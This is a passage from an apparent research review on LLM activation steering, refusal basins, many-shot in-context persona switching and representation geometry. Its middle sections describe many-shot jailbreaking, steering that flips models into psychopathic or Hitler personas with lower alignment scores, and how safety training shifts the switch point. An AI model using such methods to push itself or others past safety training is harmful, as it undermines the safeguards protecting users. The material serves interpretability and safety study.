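Error correction should also treat the model's own features differently from arbitrary directions. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, pushed activations along directions for concepts such as gender and wealth, then along mixtures of two. Suppose that a push of size 1 along either direction alone is just enough to leave the plateau. They modelled a combined push, with components $a$ and $b$, as leaving it when

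$$|a|^p + |b|^p = 1 .$$

With $p = 2$, only the total size of the push matters, so an even mixture also needs a push of size 1. With a larger $p$, it needs a push of size $2^{1/2 - 1/p}$. The median $p$ for concept directions in Gemma-2-9B was 2.3, which makes the even mixture's push about 5 per cent larger. Random directions gave values close to 2, and five other models showed the same difference between concept and random directions. The effect is small, but this may be partly because the directions are only estimates of the model's features. In a toy network with known features, $p$ was 3 to 3.4, and it fell to between 2.3 and 2.6 when the directions were moderately wrong.

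### Basins for languages and for refusal

Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, mapped such regions without looking at the model's output. They rotated an activation in small steps and measured how fast the resulting activation changed a few layers later. They call a stretch where this speed is low a basin. Between two real activations they usually found a barrier of high speed, whereas two artificial activations with matching statistics mostly shared one basin. Barrier height alone distinguished real pairs from artificial ones with a score between 0.94 and 0.996, where 0.5 is guessing.

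In Llama 3.1 8B, English and Chinese text occupied different basins, and the predicted token changed language as the activation passed from one to the other. Finlayson and colleagues used this to choose how strongly to steer each activation, aiming for the bottom of the neighbouring basin. On web text, this left 6.6 per cent of the top predictions in a language other than Chinese, compared with 8.2 per cent for the best fixed strength. The gain is modest, but it shows that the sensitivity of four middle layers contains information about where the output will switch.

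They also found two basins along the direction that separates refusing from complying in Llama 3 8B Instruct. The model normally answers "Why is the sky blue?", but it refused when they moved the activation at the first token of its reply into the refusal basin. The activations at later tokens then tended to fall into that basin without further steering. This demonstration used a single harmless question. If the result holds more widely, a ridge separates refusal from compliance, unlike ages or dates, which have intermediate values.

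### Regions defined by where activations cluster

Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, divide activation space in another way. Their model treats the activations as a collection of overlapping clouds, each with a centre $\mu_k$ and ten directions $W_k$ along which it mainly varies. An activation in cloud $k$ is then approximately

$$x \approx \mu_k + W_k z ,$$

where $z$ is a list of ten numbers. Each cloud is thus a small, flat approximation to whatever curved shape the activations form. Shafran and colleagues fitted 12 such models, with about 1,000, 8,000 or 32,000 clouds, to two layers each of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. Each fit used 100 million activations.

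Some clouds covered a broad theme, such as film genres, and others a single word, such as "National". As the number of clouds grew, Gemma's became mostly narrow, while Llama's stayed mostly broad. Concepts often spanned several neighbouring clouds. Of 670 clouds, 61 per cent shared a theme with at least one of their three nearest neighbours, and 20 per cent with all three.

These clouds show where activations are common, not where the output stays the same, so they are not stable regions. The researchers also chose the number of clouds in advance. Position within a cloud can also affect the output a great deal. When Shafran and colleagues edited Gemma's activations to change its answers to multiple-choice questions, they succeeded 80 per cent of the time using centres and directions together, but only 39 per cent using centres alone. Interpolating between neighbouring centres would show whether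 the output ever jumps at the boundary between clouds.

### Massive activations and region migration

A few numbers in a network's activations, typically fewer than ten, can be orders of magnitude larger than the rest. Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness*, argue that these massive activations keep the network away from the points where its units switch on or off. For a ReLU unit with weights $w$ and bias $b$, the distance from an activation $x$ to the switching boundary is

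$$\frac{|w \cdot x + b|}{\|w\|} .$$

For $w = (0.6, 0.8)$, $b = 0$ and $x = (1, -0.5)$, the distance from $x$ to the unit's boundary is 0.2, so a shift of 0.3 can switch the unit off. If the first entry of $x$ grows to 100, the distance becomes 59.6 and the same shift can no longer switch it off.

During training, these boundaries move away from the data, which is called region migration. In the language model Pythia 1.4B, this happened as massive activations appeared and the model became more robust to small, deliberately chosen changes to its token embeddings. To test whether the large activations caused this robustness, Fahradyan and colleagues set the four largest to zero in a small GPT trained on Shakespeare. The share of predictions that withstood such changes fell from 59 to 2 per cent, compared with 57 per cent when they zeroed four random activations.

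However, zeroing the massive activations also cut the model's ordinary accuracy from 63 to 26 per cent, whereas earlier work had found that replacing them with their average value does almost no harm. Some of the lost robustness may therefore reflect a badly damaged model.

The regions in this work are the small linear pieces, many of which fit inside one stable region. Region migration is also a transition during training, when the boundaries move relative to the data, and doesn't describe an activation crossing a boundary when the prompt changes. Massive activations could help explain why outputs are stable near real data, but not where a stable region ends.

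### Plateaus and smooth steering

Sharp edges seem to conflict with the gradual changes that Wurgaft and colleagues saw when they steered along a curve. The two kinds of experiment used different paths, layers and features, and any of these differences could explain the apparent conflict.

The path matters, because Wurgaft and colleagues saw jumps when they steered between the same endpoints in a straight line. Keeping the activation's length constant is not enough to remove the plateaus, since Heimersheim and Mendel found them on both straight and constant-length paths. But the path can't be the full explanation, because Gupta and colleagues saw steps while following the weekday curve in an early layer. Wurgaft and colleagues also plotted the average over 16 prompts, which may account for some of the smoothness.

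The evidence that the edited layer matters is stronger. Shinkle and Heimersheim varied both the layer they edited in GPT-2 Large and the layer where they measured the result, and found that each additional layer between the two made the plateaus flatter and the edges sharper. Janiak and colleagues found smoother curves when they edited Qwen2-1.5B after layer 7 instead of layer 1, though a clear jump remained. Wurgaft and colleagues edited a late layer, which left few later layers in which a step could develop.

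The kind of feature probably matters too. There are natural intermediate values between two ages but not between "very" and "in". Raval, Song and colleagues (2026) found in *Curveball Steering* that the ratio of curved to straight-line distance varies considerably between concepts, and that their curved method helped most where the ratio was high. Finlayson and colleagues expect manifolds mainly among very similar activations, such as those for one word in slightly different contexts. But the smooth results for ages and for the means of number sequences come from late layers, so we can't separate the effect of the feature from that of the layer. Steering an age along its curve at every layer, one prompt at a time, would help separate them.

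Plateaus and manifolds may also be compatible. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim point out that later layers might return an activation to the manifold after a small push away from it. The output would then be insensitive to small movements off the manifold but could still change steadily as the activation moves along it.

### Boundaries that no prompt reaches

The main limit of these experiments, as with steering halfway between two weekdays, is that there may be no real prompt that produces the interpolated activation. For example, no text ends in a token that is 60 per cent "very" and 40 per cent "in". When the two passages are unrelated, even the end of the path is artificial, because the last token's activation from one passage follows the words of the other. Heimersheim and Mendel warned that their own results might show only that "GPT2 is weird if you go off distribution".

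*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant et al., 2025) found that many common interventions push activations outside their natural range. This is harmless if later layers ignore the difference, but misleading if the edit activates pathways the model doesn't normally use, since these can produce the expected behaviour for the wrong reason. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) notes that in a real network, researchers have no ground truth for telling which interventions worked as intended.

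Models process artificial activations differently from real ones. Finlayson and colleagues found that in many layers artificial activations tend to shrink, while real ones usually grow. The difference fades over later layers, as if the network were making the artificial activations more like real ones. A boundary halfway along a path could therefore reflect how the model processes artificial activations rather than a switch in behaviour that occurs on ordinary text.

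A boundary matters to users only if real prompts bring the activation close to it. Replacing "very" with "in" moves the activation across the boundary in one step, but we expect a different sentence to continue differently. The worrying case is a prompt that leaves the activation just short of a boundary, so that a minor addition changes the behaviour. Researchers could look for such cases by measuring how many activations from ordinary text lie near a boundary, and testing whether small changes in wording then alter the output more than usual.

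## Adding examples to the context until the behaviour flips

Interpolation can place a boundary where no real prompt puts the activations. Researchers can avoid this problem by changing the prompt instead. They add examples of a behaviour that the model normally avoids, one at a time, until the model adopts it, so every activation comes from actual text. In the invented calendar, each example raised the log-odds of "Thursday" by the same amount. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) derives a formula for real prompts, in which later examples raise the log-odds by less and steering changes how many examples the switch takes.

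### The belief model

Suppose that a model can either show a target behaviour, $c$, or keep to its usual behaviour, $c'$. Bigelow and colleagues treat the model as if it were working out which of the two the prompt calls for. After a prompt $x$, Bayes' rule gives

$$\log\frac{p(c \mid x)}{p(c' \mid x)} = \log\frac{p(c)}{p(c')} + \log\frac{p(x \mid c)}{p(x \mid c')}.$$

The first term on the right, $b$, is the log-odds of the target behaviour before any examples. It is negative if the target behaviour starts out less likely than the usual one. The second term, the evidence, measures how much better the target behaviour accounts for the examples than the usual behaviour does.

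If every example counted equally, $N$ examples would contribute an amount proportional to $N$. Earlier work on long prompts, including studies of many-shot jailbreaking (filling a prompt with examples of behaviour that training is meant to prevent), found diminishing returns that follow a power law. Bigelow and colleagues therefore let the $n$th example contribute about $A/n^{\alpha}$, with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. The total is

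$$\sum_{n=1}^{N} \frac{A}{n^{\alpha}} \approx \frac{A}{1-\alpha}\,N^{1-\alpha} = g\,N^{1-\alpha}.$$

An ideal reasoner who treated the examples as independent would have $\alpha = 0$, so $\alpha$ measures how far the model departs from that ideal. The theory doesn't explain the discount or predict its size.

The argument for steering relies on the linear representation hypothesis. If the log-odds of a concept are a linear function of the activation, then adding $m$ times a fixed vector changes them by $a\,m$, where $a$ is a constant that does not depend on the prompt. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) reaches a similar result in a simplified network, where steering multiplies each token's probability by a factor that is exponential in the steering strength. The logarithm of the ratio of two tokens' probabilities therefore changes linearly with the strength.

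Adding the three contributions gives

$$\text{log-odds} = a\,m + b + g\,N^{1-\alpha},$$

and the probability of the behaviour is the sigmoid of this sum. (One formula in the paper has a minus sign inside the sigmoid, which conflicts with its own definition of the log-odds.) At the transition point the sum is zero, so

$$N^{*} = \left[-\frac{a\,m + b}{g}\right]^{1/(1-\alpha)}.$$

### A worked example

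With $b = -4$, $g = 1$, $\alpha = 0.5$ and $a = 1$, the log-odds are $m - 4 + \sqrt{N}$. Without steering ($m = 0$), the transition point is 16 examples, and the probability of the behaviour rises from 27 per cent after 9 examples to 73 per cent after 25. Steering with $m = 1$ lowers the transition point to 9 examples.

| Steering $m$ | Probability with no examples | Examples for 12% | Examples for 50% ($N^*$) | Examples for 88% |
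|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.7% | 9 | 25 | 49 |
| 0 | 1.8% | 4 | 16 | 36 |
| 1 | 4.7% | 1 | 9 | 25 |
| 2 | 12% | 0 | 4 | 16 |

Whether this counts as a sudden switch depends partly on the scale used for the number of examples. Without steering, the climb from 12 to 88 per cent takes 32 examples, twice the number at the transition point, and looks gradual on a linear scale. On a logarithmic scale, where each step multiplies the number of examples, the same curve stays flat at first, then rises steeply.

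The steepness on that scale depends on how unlikely the behaviour was before any examples were added. Increasing $N$ by 1 per cent increases $gN^{1-\alpha}$ by about $(1-\alpha)$ per cent, and at the transition point this term equals $-(am+b)$. The slope of the log-odds there is therefore $(1-\alpha)\,|am+b|$. With $b = -10$ instead of $-4$, the transition point moves to 100 examples, and the climb from 12 to 88 per cent runs from 64 examples to 144. The number of examples slightly more than doubles over that climb, whereas with $b = -4$ it grows ninefold. If safety training only lowered $b$, the switch would require more examples, but it would also take place over a smaller relative increase in prompt length.

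The example also shows why early measurements can mislead. The log-odds are −4 with no examples and −3 with one, and a straight line through these points reaches zero at four examples, far short of the true transition at 16. A third measurement, −2 at four examples, is enough to work out $\alpha$ and get the right answer. But if someone measures −2.2 there, mistaking a probability of 12 per cent for 10, the same calculation gives a transition point of 26.

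### Testing the formula on personas

Bigelow and colleagues used five sets of 1,000 questions, each question asking whether a given statement is something the model would say. Each set matches one persona: psychopathic, Machiavellian, narcissistic, morally nihilistic, or convinced that life has no meaning. The persona would answer "yes" to half of the questions and "no" to the other half, so the model can't imitate it by always answering "yes". Each prompt contained between 0 and 128 questions with the persona's answers, followed by a new question.

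To get a steering vector, they took the average activation over one set of prompts and subtracted the average over a contrasting set. They added the vector at the layer where it had the most effect, which was layer 12 in Llama 3.1 8B, 14 in Qwen 2.5 7B and 20 in Gemma 2 9B. Steering typically worked at only one or a few layers.

For each model and persona, the researchers measured the probability of the persona's answer at every combination of 25 example counts and 29 steering strengths, averaging over 100 random selections of examples each time. They then fitted the four constants $a$, $b$, $g$ and $\alpha$ to these 725 averages. To test the fit, they left out up to three neighbouring steering strengths at a time, fitted the constants to the remaining data, and predicted the probabilities at the strengths they had left out.

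| Test | Correlation for probabilities | Correlation for transition points |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, five personas | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, same personas | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Gemma 2 9B, same personas | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.98 | not reported |
| Traits that models show more readily, such as an interest in science | 0.87 | not reported |
| Sentiment labels with swapped meanings | 0.96 | not reported |

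The larger Llama model switched after only a few examples. The task with swapped labels, in which the model had to relearn what "positive", "neutral" and "negative" meant, took many more examples than the personas did. The theory covers only a choice between two behaviours. The swapped-label task has three possible answers, but the researchers reduced them to two by measuring only the probability of the swapped label.

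### What the correlations measure

These are strong results for a formula with four constants. Bigelow and colleagues fitted the constants to a model's behaviour on a persona at some steering strengths, then predicted its behaviour on the same persona at others. Most of the held-out strengths lay between strengths used in the fit, and every fit included prompts with up to 128 examples. The cross-validation therefore did not test whether the formula can be fitted on short prompts and used to predict behaviour on long ones, which developers would more often want to do.

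The researchers predicted the switch using both the model's activations and its answers. They derived the steering vector from activations but fitted the size of its effect, $a$, to the answers. In the theory, $a$ is the squared length of the concept's own direction in activation space, but their steering vectors only approximate that direction. They also had to estimate $b$ from behaviour. A purely geometric forecast would compute both constants from activations before looking at any answers. *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) does part of this by measuring a model's leaning towards a persona from its activations as statements accumulate.

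The correlation for whole grids is also a fairly easy test, because the models reached long plateaus near 100 per cent and any curve with the right plateaus will score well. The transition points are a harder test, but correlation still does not detect some errors there. For example, predictions that were always twice the true number of examples would have a correlation of 1.

A good fit doesn't show that the model performs Bayesian inference either. The formula is a logistic regression, a standard method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes, with inputs $m$ and $N^{1-\alpha}$. Any mechanism in which examples and steering push a single quantity up or down would produce the same curve. *Belief or Circuitry?* (2026) fits this curve, with an added floor and ceiling, to a model's accuracy on graph tasks.

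Finally, the fits use averages over 100 prompts, which can hide abrupt switches on individual prompts. The transition point is where the model switches on a typical prompt, but it may switch much earlier on an individual one.

### Where steering stops adding up

The steering term works only over a limited range. In Llama 3.1 8B, the log-odds changed roughly linearly with steering strength between −3 and 3 for the psychopathic, Machiavellian and narcissistic personas, and between −1.5 and 1.5 for the other two. At very large strengths, the probability of the persona's answer went to 50 per cent, even when the prompt contained many examples that would have produced that answer without steering. Another model, phi-4-mini-instruct, showed no clear response to steering. Bigelow and colleagues suggest several possible reasons, including a non-linear representation, a poor steering vector, or a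 concept that the model doesn't represent at all.

Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, studied this breakdown on the psychopathy questions and two other sets of tasks, using the same layers of Gemma and Qwen. The log-odds rose in a straight line at small strengths, then bent and levelled off. To describe this, Xu and colleagues multiply the part that steering affects by a factor that shrinks as the activation leaves its usual region:

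$$\text{log-odds} = (a\,m + \beta)\,D(m) + b', \qquad D(m) = \left(1 + \frac{(m - m_0)^2}{L}\right)^{-p}.$$

Steering harder towards a behaviour can make it less likely. With $a = 1$, $\beta = b' = m_0 = 0$, $L = 4$ and $p = 1$, for example, the log-odds are 0.8 at $m = 1$, reach a maximum of 1 at $m = 2$, and fall to 0.38 at $m = 10$, so the probability peaks at 73 per cent and then drops to about 60.

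This formula explained more than 95 per cent of the variation in most settings, including some in which Xu and colleagues made small changes to the weights instead of adding a vector. It is also very flexible, with nine constants, including separate values of $m_0$, $L$ and $p$ for positive and negative strengths. The factor $D$ represents distance from a manifold of normal activations, but the researchers inferred it from the model's answers rather than measuring the distance.

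The probability that the model answers either "yes" or "no", the two valid answers, was highest near zero steering and fell as steering grew in either direction. An experimenter who records only the log-odds between the two can therefore miss that the model has begun to produce neither.

Examples may also change a steering vector's effect, although the formula assumes that the vector adds the same amount at every $N$. When Bigelow and colleagues computed steering vectors from prompts that already contained examples, the vectors pointed in a noticeably different direction. At equal length, they also had less effect than the original vector, for reasons the researchers could not explain. Llama-3.2-1B represents means and spreads on curved surfaces, which also casts doubt on the assumption of fixed, additive directions.

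### Biographical facts that change a persona

In the persona tests, the examples show the same behaviour that the final question measures. Examples on one subject might also change a model's answers on others, which would be more worrying. Berczi, Kim and colleagues reported such a case in *In-context learning alone can induce weird generalisation* (February 2026). They gave Llama 3.3 70B a series of questions and answers containing biographical facts about Adolf Hitler. Each fact was harmless and did not identify him on its own. They varied the number of facts, and for each number they asked the model five questions about its identity and five unrelated ones. They asked each question 20 times, always in a new conversation. Another language model judged whether the answers about identity matched Hitler, and scored the unrelated answers from 0 to 100 for alignment.

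The share of answers claiming Hitler's identity passed 50 per cent at about six facts and was close to 100 per cent by 15. The average alignment score on the unrelated questions fell from about 92 to 53 over the same transition. Elsewhere the researchers report a score as low as 20 to 30 at 32 facts, so the direction of the change is clearer than its size. On a broader set of 38 questions, many of which have little to do with the persona, the score fell only from 91 to 74.

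The belief model fits the identity curve well, but the other experiments show how much the constants vary. In GPT-4.1, the claimed identity levelled off at around 90 per cent and the alignment score stayed between 70 and 80. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS 120B was more resistant than Llama. Lists of German cities, Israeli dishes or bird names produced almost no change of persona even with 90 examples, although earlier work had produced one by fine-tuning on such lists. Berczi and colleagues suspect that the switch requires a coherent character that appears often in the training data.

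A single log-odds value per prompt is also too simple in some cases, because the same examples can support different behaviours depending on a formatting tag in the final question. The researchers mixed the biographical facts with an equal number of ordinary answers from an AI assistant, and tagged the biographical ones. The model claimed Hitler's identity almost every time when the final question also had the tag, and stayed closer to its usual self when it did not. Moving the tags to the assistant's answers reversed the pattern.

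In the belief model, fine-tuning a model on the facts would raise $b$, and contrary examples in the prompt would have to outweigh the increase. Berczi and colleagues tested this with GPT-4.1. When the model claimed the identity 71 per cent of the time, contrary examples restored 68 per cent of the lost alignment score. Later in fine-tuning, when it claimed the identity 99 per cent of the time, they restored only 14 per cent. The two identity rates correspond to log-odds of 0.9 and 4.6, so the later version should need much more contrary evidence. But in the early versions, the first four to eight contrary examples made the persona more common. The formula has no term for the examples' question-and-answer format, which the researchers think cued the persona by resembling the fine-tuning data.

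### Famous and obscure personas

In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) repeated the procedure on the same Llama model with 15 historical personas, including Charles Darwin, Marie Curie and generic figures such as an Athenian chronicler. The switch was much less uniform than the result for Hitler suggests.

| Facts in the prompt | 2 | 4 | 6 | 10 | 15 | 20 | 32 |
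|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average share of answers adopting the persona | 0% | 0.3% | 10% | 25% | 37% | 47% | 50% |

The averages combine two very different groups. The model adopted famous characters in 80 to 100 per cent of its answers and some obscure characters in none. The average would place the transition at about 32 facts, which is too late for the first group and meaningless for the second.

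Sturgeon and colleagues also tested whether the model's representation of truth changes along with its words. They trained a probe to distinguish true statements from false ones and applied it to false claims that the persona would have believed, such as that a luminiferous aether transmits light. Facts in the prompt changed what the model said but had little effect on what it represented as true. Berczi and colleagues likewise accept that personas created through a prompt are largely role-play. In the belief model, "belief" should therefore refer only to which behaviour the language model selects.

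The probe did detect a smaller effect. The biographical facts lowered its scores for all kinds of statements, but less for false claims that the persona would have believed than for other false claims on the same topics. In one middle layer, this difference was 0.88 with 10 facts and with 32, while the share of answers adopting the persona rose from 25 to 50 per cent. Facts about the wrong people produced a difference of 0.67. The difference would have predicted the switch poorly, though a probe trained on identity instead of truth might do better.

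### Thresholds in arithmetic

Arithmetic can test whether a new rule in the context overrides a strong habit. *AGI Requires a Coordination Layer on Top of Pattern Repositories* (Chang, 2026) reports that two examples using the minus sign for addition, 7 − 4 = 11 and 5 − 2 = 7, were enough to change the answer to 8 − 3 from 5 to 11 in every leading model tested.

Two examples are not always enough to identify the rule. Chang, Kaya and Chang (2025), in *Unified Cognitive Consciousness Theory*, gave four models the examples 33 − 27 = 60 and 11 − 9 = 20. Adding the numbers gives these results, but so does subtracting them and multiplying by ten. Asked for 15 − 8, DeepSeek and Gemini answered 23, while Claude and GPT-4o answered 70. In the belief model, examples that are equally likely under both rules leave the log-odds between them unchanged, so the starting log-odds determine the answer. A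 third example such as 22 − 18 = 40 would not help, because it also fits both rules.

Chang and colleagues also measured thresholds for two-digit addition in Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model. They compared ordinary base 10 with base 8, which appears in some computing contexts, and base 9, which is rare. For each base, they tested the model on 250 problems with different numbers of examples and fitted a sigmoid to its accuracy. The model needed more examples for less familiar bases, as expected if familiarity raises $b$. The thresholds are all very low, and the base 10 threshold is between zero and one example, so its exact value depends on the fitted curve.

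This study is of special interest because its theory would predict the threshold from representations. With $k$ examples, the probability of success is supposed to be the sigmoid of $\rho - d + \log k$. Here $\rho$ is the density of the examples, or how tightly their activations cluster, and $d$ is their distance from the activation that the question produces on its own. Chang and colleagues conclude that the results support the theory, but their own measurements don't:

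| Base | Examples for 50% accuracy | Density $\rho$ | Distance $d$ | $\rho - d$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.28 | 12.69 | 15.17 | −2.48 |
| 8 | 1.83 | 9.67 | 12.14 | −2.47 |
| 9 | 2.91 | 9.62 | 12.10 | −2.48 |

The difference $\rho - d$ is nearly the same for all three bases, so the formula gives each a threshold of about 12 examples, but the observed thresholds differ by a factor of ten. The paper attributes this to a tenfold advantage in density, but the densities in the table differ by a factor of only 1.3. There are other problems. The paper defines $d$ as one minus a cosine, so it can't exceed 2, and some of the equations subtract $\log k$ instead of adding it, which would make extra examples harmful. In the 2026 paper, Chang replaced the fixed threshold with a comparison between scores for the new rule and the old habit, and called the theory descriptive rather than predictive.

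### When more examples make performance worse

In the belief model, each further example makes the target behaviour more likely as long as $g$ is positive. In studies of accuracy, further examples often stop helping or make performance worse. *MatheMagic* (2025) tested models on arithmetic with altered rules and up to 512 examples. GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano improved steadily until about 32 examples and then levelled off, with no sharp threshold. Llama 3 8B improved moderately, then dropped sharply after 128. On the algebraic tasks in *Iterative In-Context Learning to Enhance LLMs Abstract Reasoning* (2025), performance levelled off at about 10 examples and in most cases declined beyond 50.

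The decline can begin much sooner. *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?* (2026) measured classification performance on a scale from 0 to 1. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.53 with no examples, 0.86 with one, and 0.55 with eight. The larger Llama 3.3 70B scored highest with no examples, at 0.91, and fell to 0.64 with two. A researcher who tested the smaller model with only zero and eight examples would conclude that examples make almost no difference.

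Part of the explanation may be that accuracy depends on more than choosing a behaviour. The persona questions need only a "yes" or a "no", and the model can already give either. In altered arithmetic, the model has to work out the rule and then apply it correctly. In *MatheMagic*, on questions where ordinary arithmetic gives the wrong answer, Qwen2.5 72B got 44 per cent right with 512 examples, but 82 per cent when it was given the rule and no examples. The model could apply the rule but often failed to infer it from examples. The number of examples is therefore a crude measure of how much a prompt pushes a model towards a new behaviour.

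## How the context rearranges representations

Adding text to a prompt changes a model's activations as well as its answers. If the activations rearranged before the answers changed, someone monitoring the activations could predict the switch. Testing whether this happens requires a task in which researchers know what the new arrangement should look like.

### Familiar words on an arbitrary grid

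Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations*, placed sixteen common words, such as "apple", "milk" and "sand", at random on a four-by-four grid. They then moved repeatedly to a random horizontal or vertical neighbour and gave Llama 3.1 8B the list of words visited. They did not mention the grid in the prompt. Any neighbour of the last word is a correct continuation, so they measured accuracy as the total probability the model gave to those neighbours.

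The researchers averaged each word's activations over the last 50 tokens. They then plotted the sixteen averages along the two directions of greatest variation, the first two principal components. With enough context, the points in layer 26 of 32 formed a slightly distorted copy of the grid.

They measured this rearrangement with the Dirichlet energy,

$$E = \sum_{i,j} A_{ij}\,\|h_i - h_j\|^2,$$

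where $h_i$ is the average activation of word $i$, and $A_{ij}$ is 1 for neighbours on the graph and 0 for all other pairs. The energy is low when neighbours have similar activations. For three words in a row whose activations are the single numbers 0, 1 and 2, it is 4, because the sum counts each pair twice. If the activations are 0, 2 and 1, it is 10.

The energy fell as the context grew and reached its minimum shortly before accuracy began to climb quickly. Park and colleagues conclude that the model learns the structure before it can make valid predictions. The climb began later on larger grids, following a power law in grid width. Someone who had measured a few small grids could therefore estimate where the climb would begin on a larger one without examining any activations.

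Park and colleagues call the reorganisation "sudden" in their abstract but write in a caption that the model "continuously develops" the representation. "Continuously" fits the data better, because accuracy plotted against the logarithm of the context length rises slowly and then more steeply, with a kink but no jump. They located the kink by fitting two straight lines, a method that finds a kink in any smooth curve that bends upwards. They compare the change to percolation, in which adding links one by one to a network eventually joins most of it into one piece, but they call the analogy loose because testing it would require graphs that differ in size by a factor of at least 100.

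### Copying heads or an internal map

*In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* (Arditi, 2026) offers a simpler explanation than the one the order of events suggests, in which the model builds a map of the graph and then uses it. An induction circuit is a pair of attention heads that copies from earlier text. A previous-token head adds information about the preceding word to each position, and an induction head uses it to find what followed the current word last time. If "apple bird" occurred earlier, the circuit predicts "bird" after the next "apple". Consecutive words in a random walk are always neighbours in the graph, so copying gives a valid next word without a map.

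To test this, Arditi set the output of selected heads to zero:

| Heads switched off | Accuracy | Grid shape in the activations |
|---|---|---|
| None | about 90% | clear |
| 32 random heads | about 85% | not reported |
| 32 induction heads | about 40% | still clear |
| 32 previous-token heads | about 30% | lost |

The induction heads matter for accuracy but not for the shape. Arditi attributes the shape to the previous-token heads, which mix each word's activation with that of a neighbour. In a simulation with sixteen random vectors, adding the average of its neighbours to each vector was enough to produce a grid.

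The reason is easiest to see with ten words arranged in a ring. Suppose the words start with perpendicular vectors of length 1, and each word's new vector is its original vector plus half of each neighbour's. The cosine similarity of the new vectors is 0.67 for neighbours, 0.17 for words two steps apart and 0 for words further apart. The similarity depends only on the distance around the ring, the same condition that put the months on a circle.

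Neighbour mixing alone doesn't explain the timing, as Arditi acknowledges. Previous-token heads work from the start of the prompt, but the grid becomes visible only after many tokens. Yang, Tanaka and Hu (2025) partly explain this delay in *Provable Low-Frequency Bias of In-Context Learning of Representations*. They studied a simplified transformer, taking its attention patterns as given, and proved that all occurrences of a word approach one shared activation. After $k$ tokens, the remaining difference is at most proportional to $1/\sqrt{k}$. On this account, the shape emerges gradually as the differences between occurrences fade.

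There is also some evidence that the model uses the shape. *In context learning representations, byproduct or mechanism?* (Ransome, 2026) reports that accuracy fell from 89 to 70 per cent when a three-dimensional subspace containing the grid was removed from the activations. Removing three random dimensions had no effect, but that is a weak control because the space has 4,096 dimensions. Switching off 32 copying heads lowered accuracy to 28 per cent. Removing the subspace as well lowered it to 20 per cent, close to the 19 per cent expected from guessing.

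*Belief or Circuitry?* compares the two explanations using prompts that alternate between walks on a grid and walks on a ring, in segments of 100 tokens. In its version of the belief model, a graph starts with lower log-odds the more bits it takes to list its links, which is 64 for the ring and 96 for the grid. The language model needed more context for the grid than for the ring, and more still as the share of ring segments grew. The researchers argue that a copying circuit would treat both graphs alike. But copying could also produce these differences, because more ring text leaves fewer grid examples to copy, and each word on the ring has only two neighbours, so each pair recurs more often.

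When the two graphs shared the same sixteen words in equal proportions, the activations showed both shapes in perpendicular subspaces. The researchers expected pure copying to produce a single blend. However, principal components are always perpendicular, and mixing in neighbours from both graphs might also produce both shapes. The researchers' normalised Dirichlet energy, which is lower for better structure, also rose from 0.785 to 0.828 as the context grew, indicating worse structure.

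They also took the last token's activation from a prompt based on one graph and inserted it into a prompt based on the other graph that ended in the same word. In late layers, this transferred almost all of the preference for the first graph, including for links that never occurred in the receiving prompt. But those links had almost certainly occurred in the first prompt, so the activation could have just carried an answer the model had already copied. Steering gives better evidence. Adding the average difference between grid and ring activations to new ring prompts produced 45 per cent of the full shift towards the grid, while random and shuffled versions of the vector did almost nothing.

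The paper concludes that copying and structure inference work side by side. A map alone can't explain the model's performance, because accuracy depends so heavily on the copying heads. The shape is probably not a pure by-product either, but the evidence for this comes from Ransome's experiment and the steering result, and both need stronger controls.

### Straighter paths

*Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models* (Hosseini, Li and colleagues, 2026) measures how straight a path Gemma-2-27B's activations follow from one token to the next. If $x_k$ is the activation at token $k$, each step is $v_k = x_{k+1} - x_k$, and the curvature is the average angle between successive steps. This angle is 0 on a straight line and about 120 degrees if the activations are unrelated vectors of equal length. Straightening is the curvature in the first layer minus the curvature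 in a later one. The idea behind the measure is that a model could predict the next token more easily by extending a straight path.

For ordinary prose, the path of the representations straightened most in layers 15 to 25, and it straightened much less after the researchers shuffled the tokens. For a six-by-six grid of words, the path became straighter as the context grew from 64 to 1,024 tokens. Straightening correlated at 0.99 with the logits of valid neighbours, and at 0.87 with the margin between those logits and the logits of other words. These correlations come from only five context lengths, and any two quantities that grow steadily with context would correlate.

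In a harder version of the task, each of sixteen grid positions had four words, and the walk showed one of the four at random. The researchers kept certain word pairs out of the context, then tested the model on them. The model still favoured the correct words, though less than for pairs it had seen, and the path still straightened. Copying exact pairs can't explain this, but a looser circuit that copies from similar words could, because the four words at each position had related meanings.

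Straightening and learning were no longer linked in few-shot prompts, which give worked examples before the final question. When the model had to name a country's capital, the path through the fixed formatting between question and answer became straighter with each example, but the path through the answer did not change. With riddles, the path through the answer was less straight after eight examples than after none.

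Hosseini and colleagues analysed only correct answers in the few-shot tasks. Their results therefore show that a model can succeed without further straightening, but not whether right and wrong answers differ in straightness. The researchers suggest that models use different mechanisms for different kinds of context. They made no interventions, so the straightening could be a side effect even on the grids.

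### A stated rule against the calendar

A model's existing representation can make a new one hard to see. Park and colleagues also put the seven weekdays on a ring in a scrambled order. With enough context, the model's predictions followed the new order, but the ordinary weekly circle still occupied the first two principal components. The new ring appeared only in the third and fourth, so a plot of just the first two would not have shown it.

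In *Context Is King*, David and Fomin (2026) stated the new order as a rule instead of teaching it through examples, and got a different result. They compared the distances between activations with the distances around each ring, using a rank correlation that is 1 for a perfect match. In the 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4, the correlation was 0.87 for the stated order and −0.03 for the ordinary week. When the rule described parents and children instead of an order, the seven days separated into the levels of a tree.

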